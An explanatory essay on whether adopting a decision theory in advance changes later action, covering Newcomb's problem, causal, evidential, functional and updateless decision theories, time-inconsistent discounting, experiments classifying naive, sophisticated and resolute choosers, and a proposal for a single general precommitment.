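# Can adopting a decision theory in advance change what an agent does?

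## What is in dispute: choosing a decision rule and acting on it

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing among options, given what an agent believes and prefers. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and much of their debate concerns a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

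| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who think about the problem usually reach a firm opinion, and they disagree. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

A further, practical question is whether adopting a decision theory changes what an agent later does. Someone might conclude from the arguments that one box is the right answer, adopt a decision theory that recommends it, and face the boxes only years later. The same question arises in ordinary life when someone settles on a rule, such as eating sensibly, and then meets a case in which the rule is unwelcome. A precommitment is any step that an agent takes in advance to settle a later choice, whether or not the step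 succeeds. It can be general, committing the agent to a rule whose particular demands they will work out later, or concrete, committing them to do one specified thing in one specified situation. The dispute is over whether a general commitment can take the place of many concrete ones.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. The prediction has already been made, so no act can affect it. Let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the causal agent takes both. A good predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

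Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that it would be happiest to learn it had performed. It calculates each act's expected value using probabilities conditional on that act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99 per cent accuracy. Taking box B alone then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only box B and usually receives $1,000,000.

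Evidential reasoning does worse in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal lung cancer, which 99 per cent of people with the lesion get, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The causal agent smokes, since abstaining would not prevent cancer. The evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so gives up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit.

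Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the lesion problem. In their functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act, and it asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor has a model of the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 without any signal passing between them. The agent therefore expects the predictor's model to choose as it does, and it compares taking one box with the million probably there to taking two boxes with the million probably missing. A lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning,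 so the agent disregards the lesion's correlation with smoking and smokes.

Yudkowsky set out the forerunner of this theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). The LessWrong Wiki, the reference site of a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, summarizes the forerunner as the view that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they implement.

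When critics object that causal decision theory leaves its followers poor, causal theorists usually reply that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and that any rule would look good if somebody paid its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a set-up could work this way. For example, a predictor could reward only people who choose whatever comes first in the alphabet. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because Newcomb's predictor responds to the act she foresees, whatever the reasoning behind it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it will not persuade a causal theorist who holds that anyone facing a full box B would have been $1,000 richer for taking box A too.

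### Precommitment and reflective consistency

Causal theorists agree with everyone else about the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent hears about the game before the predictor makes her prediction, and can irrevocably bind himself to take only box B. Binding himself causes the million to be there, so a causal agent will do it. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer the same agent a chance to bind himself against smoking in the lesion problem. He will refuse, because binding himself would not lower his chances of cancer. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to stick to diets. Once they resolve to do something, they do it, with no later chance to reconsider. For them, resolving to take only box B would be as good as pressing a button that locks the choice in.

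Actual people have no such button, and it is not obvious what counts as a precommitment without one. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a page on the same reference site, uses the term for anything from a bare decision to follow through, to a penalty large enough to deter a change of mind. Game theorists usually mean the penalty. The page also separates getting the million from being bound. A precommitment earns the million if the predictor can detect it, and it binds the agent to the act if the agent does in fact follow through. The second condition explains almost nothing about how commitment works, since it amounts to saying that commitments bind the people who keep them, but it correctly identifies the difficulty as whether the agent will follow through.

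An agent is reflectively consistent when the choice it makes at the time is the one it would have wanted to fix beforehand. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent whenever it wishes it had a different decision procedure. A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's problem has such a wish. By its own standards, it would do well to add "except in Newcomb's problem, where I take only box B" to its rule, because doing so in time would cause the million to be there.

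Yudkowsky does not think that every wish to use a different decision rule shows a flaw in the agent's reasoning. If a superintelligent being threatens to kill a parent's daughter unless the parent chooses boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences, the parent will wish to be an alphabetical chooser, even though nothing is wrong with how the parent reasons now. An agent can also be consistent for a trivial reason, such as valuing its own way of thinking above any sum of money.

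Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional agents do not need binding precommitments. The same function gives the same output for the same input today and tomorrow, so the agent does when the time comes whatever it would have wanted to fix in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* offers a different way to reconcile plan and act. A rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, which prompts the favourable prediction and then the act. On this view, cultivating the disposition is rational even though one-boxing itself is not.

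Both accounts assume an agent whose settled way of choosing determines what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares get this by treating the agent as a function. The causal theorist gets it from the word "cultivating", which has to mean acquiring a way of choosing that the agent will then act on. Neither account explains how a human being gets into such a state, which is a separate question.

The obvious way to fail to act on a chosen decision rule is akrasia, the philosophical term for acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A person can endorse one-boxing, remember having endorsed it, and take both boxes anyway. Psychologists often describe such lapses by distinguishing System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. People use System 2 to work through a decision theory, but System 1 drives much of what they do from minute to minute.

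### The exchange on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong argued over this in 2009, before Yudkowsky had published either paper, in a thread that began on another subject. On 4 June, taw's *Post Your Utility Function* described a failed experiment in listing the things taw wanted and giving each a point value. Taw often answered no to the question "If I had X, would I take Y instead?" and also answered no when X and Y were reversed. Two months later taw judged the numbers completely wrong.

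In the comments, pjeby, who made training recordings about decision-making, replied that human wants depend on context and have separate positive and negative sides, so one number cannot capture them. Other commenters objected that a function can take context as an input and still return a single number. Pjeby also argued that choosing by such a number has drawbacks of its own, an objection that has held up better. Pjeby took most of this view from Robert Fritz, the author of *The Path of Least Resistance* and *Creating*, and added, among other things, the link to Systems 1 and 2.

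pjeby distinguished between owning a decision and letting a formula make it. Someone who has finished a calculation might think "the math says do this, so I guess I'll do that", or "after considering the math, I have decided to do this." pjeby held that these similar sentences reflect very different states of mind. A person who has fully decided treats the decision as territory to defend, which changes what they notice and how hard they try. People who have just bought a car start seeing that model everywhere, but they don't start seeing more cars in general. Similarly, pjeby argued, someone who owns a decision to get a particular result begins to notice whatever bears on that result, while someone who has let a formula decide has no such stake.

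The main illustration is a person who starts dieting because they are twenty pounds overweight. As the diet works and their weight falls, that reason weakens. Near the target weight the person eats carelessly again, and a cycle of stopping and starting sets in. An exercise programme has a similar weakness if someone adopts it while feeling well and happy, without considering the days when they will be running late or feeling low. On such a day the conditions behind the decision no longer hold, so the person abandons it. pjeby regards these as conditional decisions, and holds that a commitment needs a further, partly emotional step that makes the decision independent of the circumstances that prompted it. The examples are plausible but anecdotal. For research on how reasoning turns into action, pjeby pointed to a body of experiments on abstract and concrete thinking.

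Another commenter brought decision theory into the discussion with a counterexample. They imagined a person who was emotionally committed to "shut up and multiply", a LessWrong slogan for trusting the expected-value calculation, and had made it part of their identity. This person would have taken ownership before calculating anything, so no gap would remain between the answer and the decision. In reply, pjeby said that such a person owns only the method. They would be attending to the mathematics rather than to the situation in which they had to act, and they could still redo the calculation at a bad moment.

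From there pjeby concluded more generally that committing once to behave consistently will not make people act as they would if they committed separately to each act the theory recommends. According to pjeby, people who adopt a time-management system are trying the same shortcut. They hope that committing to the system will spare them the separate decisions, and they are usually disappointed, for reasons unrelated to the system's merits.

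Other commenters objected strongly. To show that a calculation can change its answer, pjeby had used Newcomb's problem. The calculation favours taking one box if it is done beforehand, and two if it is done in front of the boxes. One commenter replied that something is badly wrong with a calculation whose result depends on when it is done. Another added that the example depends on which mathematics the person has committed to, and that Yudkowsky already claimed to have an analysis in favour of one box. Both objections succeed against the example. A causal agent's answer does shift once the prediction is in the past, but a functional agent's does not, so anyone who adopts a functional theory has adopted a rule that already excludes the shift. Only the psychological part of pjeby's point still holds. A person who reopens the question with $1,000 in plain view may make a mistake or find a convenient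 exception, even if the theory always gives the same answer when applied correctly.

The longest part of the argument concerned reflective consistency. A commenter whom another participant calls Vladimir maintained that certain people could conceivably precommit to following their calculations, at least where the calculations are available and they know exactly what to do. In reply, pjeby agreed that they could, but said they would get only the illusion of consistency. One reader tried to clear up the resulting confusion by suggesting that pjeby meant a way of thinking, which a person might fail to use when it was needed. The response was that reflective consistency is a property of behaviour, not a way of thinking, and that anyone who behaves as a reflectively consistent agent would behave is one.

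This is correct, or nearly so, as a point about definitions, and it rules out the idea that someone whose acts are all consistent could be under an illusion of consistency. It does not show that adopting the theory makes anyone's acts consistent. In a clearer formulation, pjeby argued that a person with one general commitment will have different perceptions and motivations from a person with many specific ones, and will act differently as a result. That is a causal claim about people, and it could easily be false.

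One critic found the picture unrealistic, with its "difficult rituals" for getting from reason to action, and objected that akrasia is not universal, since people often work out what to do and then do it. pjeby denied having called akrasia inevitable, and replied that it arises when motives conflict and the person has not settled the conflict in enough detail for System 1 to make the right choice unaided. This is a significant concession, because it limits the thesis to cases of temptation or frustration. When there is no conflicting motive, a general commitment may be enough.

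In perhaps the most useful reply, a commenter agreed that ownership matters but asked why it could not come after the decision. One could decide by calculation and then work on making the decision one's own. The commenter had done this, apparently with success, and said that stopping to calculate had also sometimes prevented a wholehearted commitment to the wrong thing, such as doing nothing or doing something counterproductive. In response, pjeby said from experience that people do better when they fully execute a mediocre plan than when they half-heartedly execute a perfect one.

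Neither side offered much evidence. The commenter kept the examples private, and pjeby was generalising from personal observation. But their positions are closer than the tone of the thread suggests. If calculation selects the act and another process then attaches the person to it, the person still has to go through that second process for each act, which is most of what pjeby was asking for.

pjeby also conceded in the thread that someone might be able to commit to a rule that included the steps for bringing System 1 along in each case. The difficulty, pjeby thought, was describing the circumstances both concretely and comprehensively. Critics could have made more of this concession, since it leaves some room for proposals like the "generalized precommitment" in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a single promise to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted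 to.

### Six claims

pjeby's comments mix several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Six of them are specific enough to assess with argument or evidence.

1. Following a calculation also requires not redoing it. Someone who means to act on an answer has to leave the question closed, because a second calculation at the moment of action may come out differently. For a causal agent in Newcomb's problem this follows from the theory itself. For a person with a functional theory it depends on how well people reason when they would like a particular answer.

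2. One general commitment cannot replace many specific ones. The telling comparison is between people who adopt a principle and people who commit separately to the acts that the same principle recommends. If the adopters act just as reliably, the claim is wrong.

3. Commitment to being a certain kind of person breeds selective perception and hypocrisy. Someone who resolves to be a good person, on pjeby's account, notices their own good deeds, overlooks the rest, and comes to see whatever they already wanted to do as good. A person who resolved to be reflectively consistent would keep an equally flattering record. There was a rival view in the thread, that "I will do this because that's the kind of person I am" gives people a personal stake in acting well. Both effects could be real, in which case it matters which is larger.

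4. The mind delivers results at the level of abstraction at which a person decides. Decide in the abstract to be good, pjeby warned, and you will be good only in the abstract. That is too loose to test as it stands. A tighter version is that people who think of an intended act in concrete terms are more likely to perform it than people who think of it in general terms.

5. The detail needed grows with the temptation. If so, specific commitments should help most where the pull in the other direction is strongest, and should add little where it is weak. One could accept that specific commitments work better than general ones and still reject this, if the advantage turned out to be the same everywhere.

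6. A decision that rests on conditions lapses when they change. This one needs careful handling, because "when X happens, I will do Y" is a conditional decision too. There, X is the cue for acting. In the diet the condition is the reason for acting, and pjeby blamed the lapse on the loss of the reason. Some lapses are perfectly sensible, since a dieter who has reached a healthy weight has no cause to go on losing more, and pjeby accepted that there is a trade-off between staying free to change one's mind for good reasons and being open to changing it for bad ones. The cases that count in favour of the claim are those where the decision lapses although the person still wants the result.

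## Why a plan can look wrong when the time comes to act

An agent can make a plan, learn nothing surprising afterwards, reason without error, and still reach a different conclusion when the time comes to act. One possible reason is that its wants have changed. This is mostly what happens to dieters, when a reward that looked small from a distance looks large up close. An agent whose wants have not changed can also abandon a plan if its act can no longer bring about the benefit that made the plan attractive. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent wants money as much as it ever did, but the prediction has already been made, so its choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

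### When a nearby reward changes what the agent wants

People and other animals give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, V is its value to the person now, and k measures how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose k is 1 per day and someone can have either 30 units on a certain day or 100 units three days later.

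| When the person compares them | Value of the 30 units | Value of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the smaller reward | 30/11 = 2.7 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| One day before | 30/2 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 |
| At the moment | 30/1 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 |

The two values are equal when 30/(1 + D) = 100/(4 + D), which gives D = 2/7 of a day. Until about seven hours before the smaller reward, the person wants to wait for the larger one. After that they want the 30 units, although neither reward has changed.

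The reversal happens because the formula discounts the larger reward more for the three extra days as the choice gets closer. Ten days before the choice, the extra days raise the denominator from 11 to 14, which reduces the larger reward's value by about a fifth. At the moment of choice, they raise it from 1 to 4, which reduces the value by three quarters.

Under exponential discounting, a reward keeps the same fraction d of its value for each day of delay, so a reward of A units delayed by D days is worth V = A × d^D. Three extra days always multiply the value by d³, however far off the rewards are. Suppose a person can choose between 30 units and 100 units three days later. If d is 0.8, the larger reward is worth 51.2 units on the day the smaller one is available, and it is worth about 1.7 times as much as the smaller one on that day and every earlier day. If d is 0.6, the larger reward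 is worth only 21.6 units on that day, and the person prefers the 30 units all along. This person is very impatient but never changes their mind, so impatience alone does not explain why people abandon plans.

A k of 1 per day makes the arithmetic easy but is extreme, since it would make $100 a year away worth 27 cents. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites several psychological experiments suggesting that people's discount curves do cross, so they prefer the larger reward when both are far off and the smaller one when it is close. Its example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more small indulgence before starting.

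*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) introduced the problem to economics. Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period, picks the best schedule today, and can reconsider it later. That person might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or simply because the date is getting closer. The birthday causes no inconsistency because it falls on the same date whenever they plan, but the date gets nearer every day, so giving weight to nearness can make them want to change the schedule later.

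Strotz proved that when a person weights future dates by how near they are, they will still endorse their earlier plan at every later date only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate. In that case, someone dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same division in 1956 as in 1957. With any other discount function, they keep making new plans and following only the start of each, so what they consume may match none of them. Strotz thought that people who don't notice this inconsistency typically become spendthrifts.

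In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts to guard against their own impulses, though buying in bulk would have been cheaper. Ainslie credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for such measures to the shape of the discount function.

Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person's preferences conflicting over time, and he did not assume that the earlier preference was the true one and the later one a kind of malfunction. He held that it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it used to be the best one, but he did expect a rational person to take the coming conflict into account.

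### When the benefit is already out of reach

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent reverses its judgment even though its preferences stay the same. Before a 99 per cent accurate predictor makes her prediction, the agent's choice can still affect what she does, so it calculates the same expected values as an evidential agent does in front of the boxes. Binding itself to one box is worth $990,000 and binding itself to both is worth $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to be bound to one box instead of two.

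Once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both adds $1,000 whatever box B holds, so the same agent now wants to take both. Its decision rule and preferences have not changed. The only difference is that its act can no longer influence the prediction.

Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure but a more ordinary predictor. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver in the area will take him home for a large reward, which the man can pay only once he gets there. Whenever he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. The only relevant things he cares about are getting home and keeping his money. Once he is home, paying would only lose him money, so he would not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

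Greene (2013) assigns numbers to the case in *Rationality and Success*. The reward is $1,000, the rescue is worth $1,000,000, and the chance of rescue is 90 per cent for a man who would pay and 10 per cent for a man who would not. Being a man who would pay is therefore worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and being one who would not is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. But at the front door, paying is worth $1,000 less than not paying.

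In Parfit's case, the hitchhiker fails because he cannot hide what he believes he will do. Greene argues that the driver instead needs a reliable prediction of the payment itself, and that the hitchhiker's present beliefs and intentions are useful only as evidence about that. A driver who sees that the hitchhiker sincerely expects to pay may still think that he will change his mind, and would then have no reason to stop. This seems right, and it means that an agent cannot get the benefits of a commitment just by meaning it at the time if a good enough predictor can tell that the resolution will not last.

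If the hitchhiker can bind himself to pay, perhaps with a drug or some device, he should do so according to every standard theory. But as Greene points out, this changes the decision problem by giving him an option that Parfit's hitchhiker lacks. It leaves open what someone should do, or will do, if he reaches the front door with nothing to make him keep his promise.

### When recalculating is harmless

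The hitchhiker at his front door knows that the prediction went in his favor, while the agent facing Newcomb's closed box does not. Greene uses the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem to show that little else separates the two cases. A rich psychologist stops you in the street on Monday and offers you $1,000. The Friday before, she put $1,000,000 in your bank account if she predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if she predicted that you would accept. In Greene's variant, called an open Newcomb problem, you can check your balance on your phone before you answer. If the million is there, you are in the same position as the hitchhiker.

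A causal agent takes the $1,000 whether or not it has checked the balance. In the closed problem, where the balance is unknown, an evidential agent refuses the $1,000 because refusing is good evidence that the million is there. In the open problem, once it has seen the million, refusing would give it no further evidence, so it takes the $1,000, even though before Friday it would have wanted to be someone who refuses.

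| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem, box B closed | Newcomb's problem, million visible | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Changes from one box to both | Changes from one box to both | Changes from paying to refusing |
| Evidential | One box throughout | Changes from one box to both | Changes from paying to refusing |
| Functional | One box throughout | One box throughout | Pays throughout |

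A functional agent keeps its answer even when it already knows the prediction, because it treats the prediction and the act as outputs of the same function. Greene proposes a different rule with similar results, "inceptive maximization", under which an agent acts on the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, instead of choosing the act that is best now.

In these cases, a functional agent can reconsider its plan as often as it likes and still follow it, and an evidential agent can do so until somebody opens the box. A causal agent that reconsiders after the prediction will abandon the plan, even if it calculates perfectly. To follow the plan, it would have to avoid recalculating, or make sure beforehand that recalculating can no longer affect what it does.

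Adopting a decision theory does not protect an agent from a change of preference, because the theory takes the agent's preferences as given. An agent that discounts hyperbolically values the same options differently ten days ahead than at the moment of choice. Functional decision theory guarantees that the same input will give the same output, but here the inputs differ, so an agent that adopts it to become reliable in Newcomb's problem may still eat a dessert it had planned to skip. An exponential discounter will never abandon a plan because of delay alone, but it will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it follows causal decision theory.

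An agent that avoids recalculating can also miss relevant changes in the facts. If a hitchhiker reaches his front door and finds that the driver has stolen his luggage, he has a new reason to keep his $1,000, but he would miss it if he followed a rule against ever reconsidering.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists distinguish three ways of dealing with a future self who will want something else. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without allowing for the change, and does the same at each later point. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and picks the best of the plans they will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if they later prefer something else.

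*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) illustrates the differences with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and the worst outcome is addiction. But if he starts, he will come to prefer carrying on to stopping. The naive man starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated man sees that he would not stop, so he never starts. The resolute man starts and stops in time, which is the outcome he wanted most.

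The naive man and the resolute man start with the same plan and act the same way at first, so neither can tell from making the plan whether he will stick to it. A man who wrongly believes he is resolute ends up worse off than one who never trusted himself. Anyone who adopts a decision theory in advance is in a similar position, since sincere adoption looks the same whether or not the person will later act on it.

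Strotz described two strategies for people who do see the conflict coming. They can precommit, by making the later choice irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan. Or they can accept that they won't follow some plans and choose among the rest. The second strategy saves Hammond's man from addiction, but it doesn't help Parfit's hitchhiker, because both he and the driver can foresee that he won't pay. Only a resolute hitchhiker gets home without a way to bind himself, which is one reason some philosophers have defended resolute choice as rational.

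### Which type are people?

Hey and Lotito ran what they believed to be the first experiment to sort people into these types, with 50 students at the University of York. They used risk instead of delay to produce the change of preference. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. This pattern violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the chances of winning divided by four.

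Suppose that someone with these preferences enters a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between £30 and the gamble on £50. At the start, they plan to gamble, because the plan gives them a 20 per cent chance of £50 overall, but if they reach the choice, they prefer the £30. Hey and Lotito also offered a way out before the lottery, which gave a 25 per cent chance of £31, and £1 otherwise. This is better than entering the lottery and then taking the £30. Naive participants turn down the way out, planning to gamble, and then take the £30. Sophisticated participants accept the way out, while resolute ones turn it down and gamble as planned.

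Each student worked through twelve problems, in three sets with different sums and probabilities, and bid in auctions for the right to play them. Hey and Lotito used the bids to estimate how much each student valued a problem at the outset. They didn't ask students about their plans because they feared that asking would prompt students to plan, and that holding them to their stated plans would turn the task into one of precommitment. They then fitted a statistical model of each type to each student's 24 choices and bids. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute model for 20 and the sophisticated model for 5.

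The labels for individual students are fairly unreliable. In experiments of this kind, people give a different answer to the same question about 25 to 35 per cent of the time, and 24 observations do not average out much of that. For one student whom Hey and Lotito labelled naive, the estimated probabilities were 63 per cent naive, 31 per cent sophisticated and 6 per cent resolute. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito. They suggested that the students, who had 15 minutes to practise and bid on each set of four problems, may have used the time to work out a strategy. If so, the resolute students had prepared for very specific choices, which they then faced almost at once.

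In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. In each of 27 problems, participants divided €40 between two options with known probabilities. The computer picked one option at random, and participants divided the money they had placed on it between two further options before a final random draw. Each participant received the winnings from one problem. They also added a myopic type, who treats the first division as if it were the last.

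The best-fitting type was resolute for 39 participants (55 per cent), sophisticated for 16, naive for 9 and myopic for 7. But for 35 of the 71, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level. Of the other 36, 61 per cent were classified as resolute. Hey and Panaccione also tested the method on simulated participants whose type they knew. It correctly classified all the naive and resolute ones and 97 per cent of the sophisticated ones, but misclassified 30 per cent of the myopic ones, usually as naive or resolute. Those simulations used a single set of moderate preferences, and the types are harder to tell apart in people whose preferences are closer to expected utility theory. The journal version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), also reports a resolute majority.

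"Resolute" may suggest more willpower than these participants needed. Someone who chooses four final amounts at the start and doesn't reconsider the problem at the second stage will fit the resolute model without having resisted anything. The choices were also only seconds or minutes apart, and participants faced no immediate temptation such as a cigarette or a cake.

A later experiment found nearly the opposite. In Georgalos's *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2020), 58 participants divided tokens among three colours of ball in a transparent blower. The balls moved too fast to count, so participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves. After learning that the ball drawn was not, say, blue, they had to revise those estimates and could move their remaining tokens between the other two colours. Most of those who departed from expected utility theory were sophisticated.

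In all three experiments, only people who depart from expected utility theory can be sorted into types, because people who follow it behave the same way whatever their type. The table counts only participants who clearly departed from the theory by each paper's own statistical test.

| Experiment | Clear departures | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 28 of 50 | 12 | 1 | 15 | not included |
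| Hey and Panaccione | 35 of 71 | 24 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Georgalos | 30 of 58 | 3 | 18 | 9 | not included |

Georgalos warns that the models describe people only "as if" they were solving the equations, and the spread in the table is a good reason to take that warning seriously. Unknown probabilities alone don't seem to explain why his participants were so rarely resolute. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues kept the two-stage layout of the Rome experiment but hid the probabilities behind flickering coloured squares. Of the 58 people who played for money, 21 were classified as resolute, only one as sophisticated, and most of the others as following expected utility theory. The share of resolute people seems to depend heavily on the task, and perhaps on how easily its layout lets them decide everything at the start.

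## One general commitment to do whatever one would have committed to

The resolute participants in these experiments saw the whole problem before they started, so they could decide every move in advance. Someone might also try to be resolute about everything at once, including situations they have not yet imagined. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the blogger Elias Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and invites readers to make it immediately.

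### How the proposal works

Schmied begins with a blackmail case. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat leaves Omega slightly worse off, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay. Once you have been threatened, paying may well be better for you than refusing. But Omega won't threaten you if it expects you to refuse. Nobody in the debate disputes that if you could force your future self to refuse, you should do so before Omega makes its prediction.

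Blackmail is one of many situations in which committing early enough gets a better result than choosing freely later. Nobody can list them all in advance, so Schmied proposes a single promise to act in every such case as the best earlier commitment would have required. He calls the merit of this "tautological", since it must be good to precommit to whatever it would be good to precommit to. The promise helps only if the agent makes it before someone predicts what the agent will do, so he asks his readers to make it immediately, on a count of three.

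From then on, the committed person asks in each new case what they would have precommitted to if they had thought of it beforehand, and then does that. Parfit's hitchhiker, standing at a cash machine in the city, concludes that he would have committed to paying, so he pays. In Schmied's telling, he still thinks that paying is "obviously irrational", but he does it because he has become the kind of person who pays.

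Schmied therefore separates decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", the study of how people should make their future selves act irrationally. He argues that someone who has made the great commitment will act as a functional agent does without having to believe anything strange about influencing the past. In a footnote, he says he thinks this framing ultimately fails and LessWrong's usual view is closer to the truth, but he expects newcomers to find commitment easier to accept.

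### Bomb*

To show how much the commitment demands, Schmied rewrites a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill and calls his version Bomb*. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and you will never meet another agent. Omega, long dead, has left you two transparent boxes, and you must take one. The right box holds a glitter bomb, which would take you hours to clean up. The left box holds a live bomb, which would burn you slowly to death, if Omega predicted that you would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. Otherwise the left box is empty. Omega's predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases. You see a live bomb in the left box.

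Going by what happens from here on, you should obviously take the right box. The committed person has to ask instead what they would have wanted to fix before Omega made its prediction. Let c be how bad the cleaning is, D how bad it is to burn to death, and ε the failure rate, 10⁻²⁴. Someone committed to the right box almost certainly finds a bomb in the left one and cleans up glitter, at an expected cost of (1 − ε)c. Someone committed to the left box almost certainly finds it empty and walks away clean, at an expected cost of εD. The left box is the better commitment whenever

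εD < (1 − ε)c, or roughly D < 10²⁴ × c.

If the cleaning takes three hours, committing to the right box would be better only if death were worse than cleaning up glitter for about 25 billion times the age of the universe. People accept a far greater chance of dying whenever they drive to a shop than they would by committing to the left box. So anyone who trades off harms in this way would have committed to the left box, and the great commitment now requires them to take it and burn.

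Functional decision theory leads to the same choice, and several critics think this refutes it. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, has called the verdict "insane". He thinks the success of a pattern of behaviour does not make each act in it rational. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, he considers it rational to take both boxes, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million dollars.

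Schmied can agree with Schwarz about the act and still defend the commitment. He defends it with a long scene in which the last person alive panics, does the calculation, curses Omega and lunges for the right box, but their hand stops inches away. The scene makes it easier to picture how a human being might make this choice, but it assumes that the hand would stop, which is the point in question.

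### Updateless and cohesive decision theory

The idea of acting as one would have committed to act is older than Schmied's name for it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out what became updateless decision theory. It asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output, and Dai asks what would follow, in every computation that calls S with the input X, if it returned Y instead of Z.

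*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) splits the theory into two ideas. The first is policy selection. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent picks the best policy before taking its own observations into account, then looks up the act the policy assigns to what it has seen. This order is why the theory is called "updateless". The second idea, which functional decision theory shares, is that the agent treats its choice as fixing what its algorithm does wherever anyone runs or models it.

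Soares and Fallenstein illustrate policy selection with a program that trades shares. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the program sends the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if nearly certain that the program will pay. A causal program that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless program compares the policies of always paying and never paying, and finds that the researcher will release the virus only under the first. It therefore adopts the second and would refuse to pay even if the virus had been released, so the researcher, who predicts this, doesn't release it.

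The order of reasoning also matters when there is no threat. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent still pays. Schmied uses a variant of this puzzle to argue that one great commitment is better than many good dispositions and rules. People form dispositions for particular kinds of cases, so they may have none that fits a case they didn't foresee. The great commitment requires them to work out, in each case, what it would have been best to commit to beforehand.

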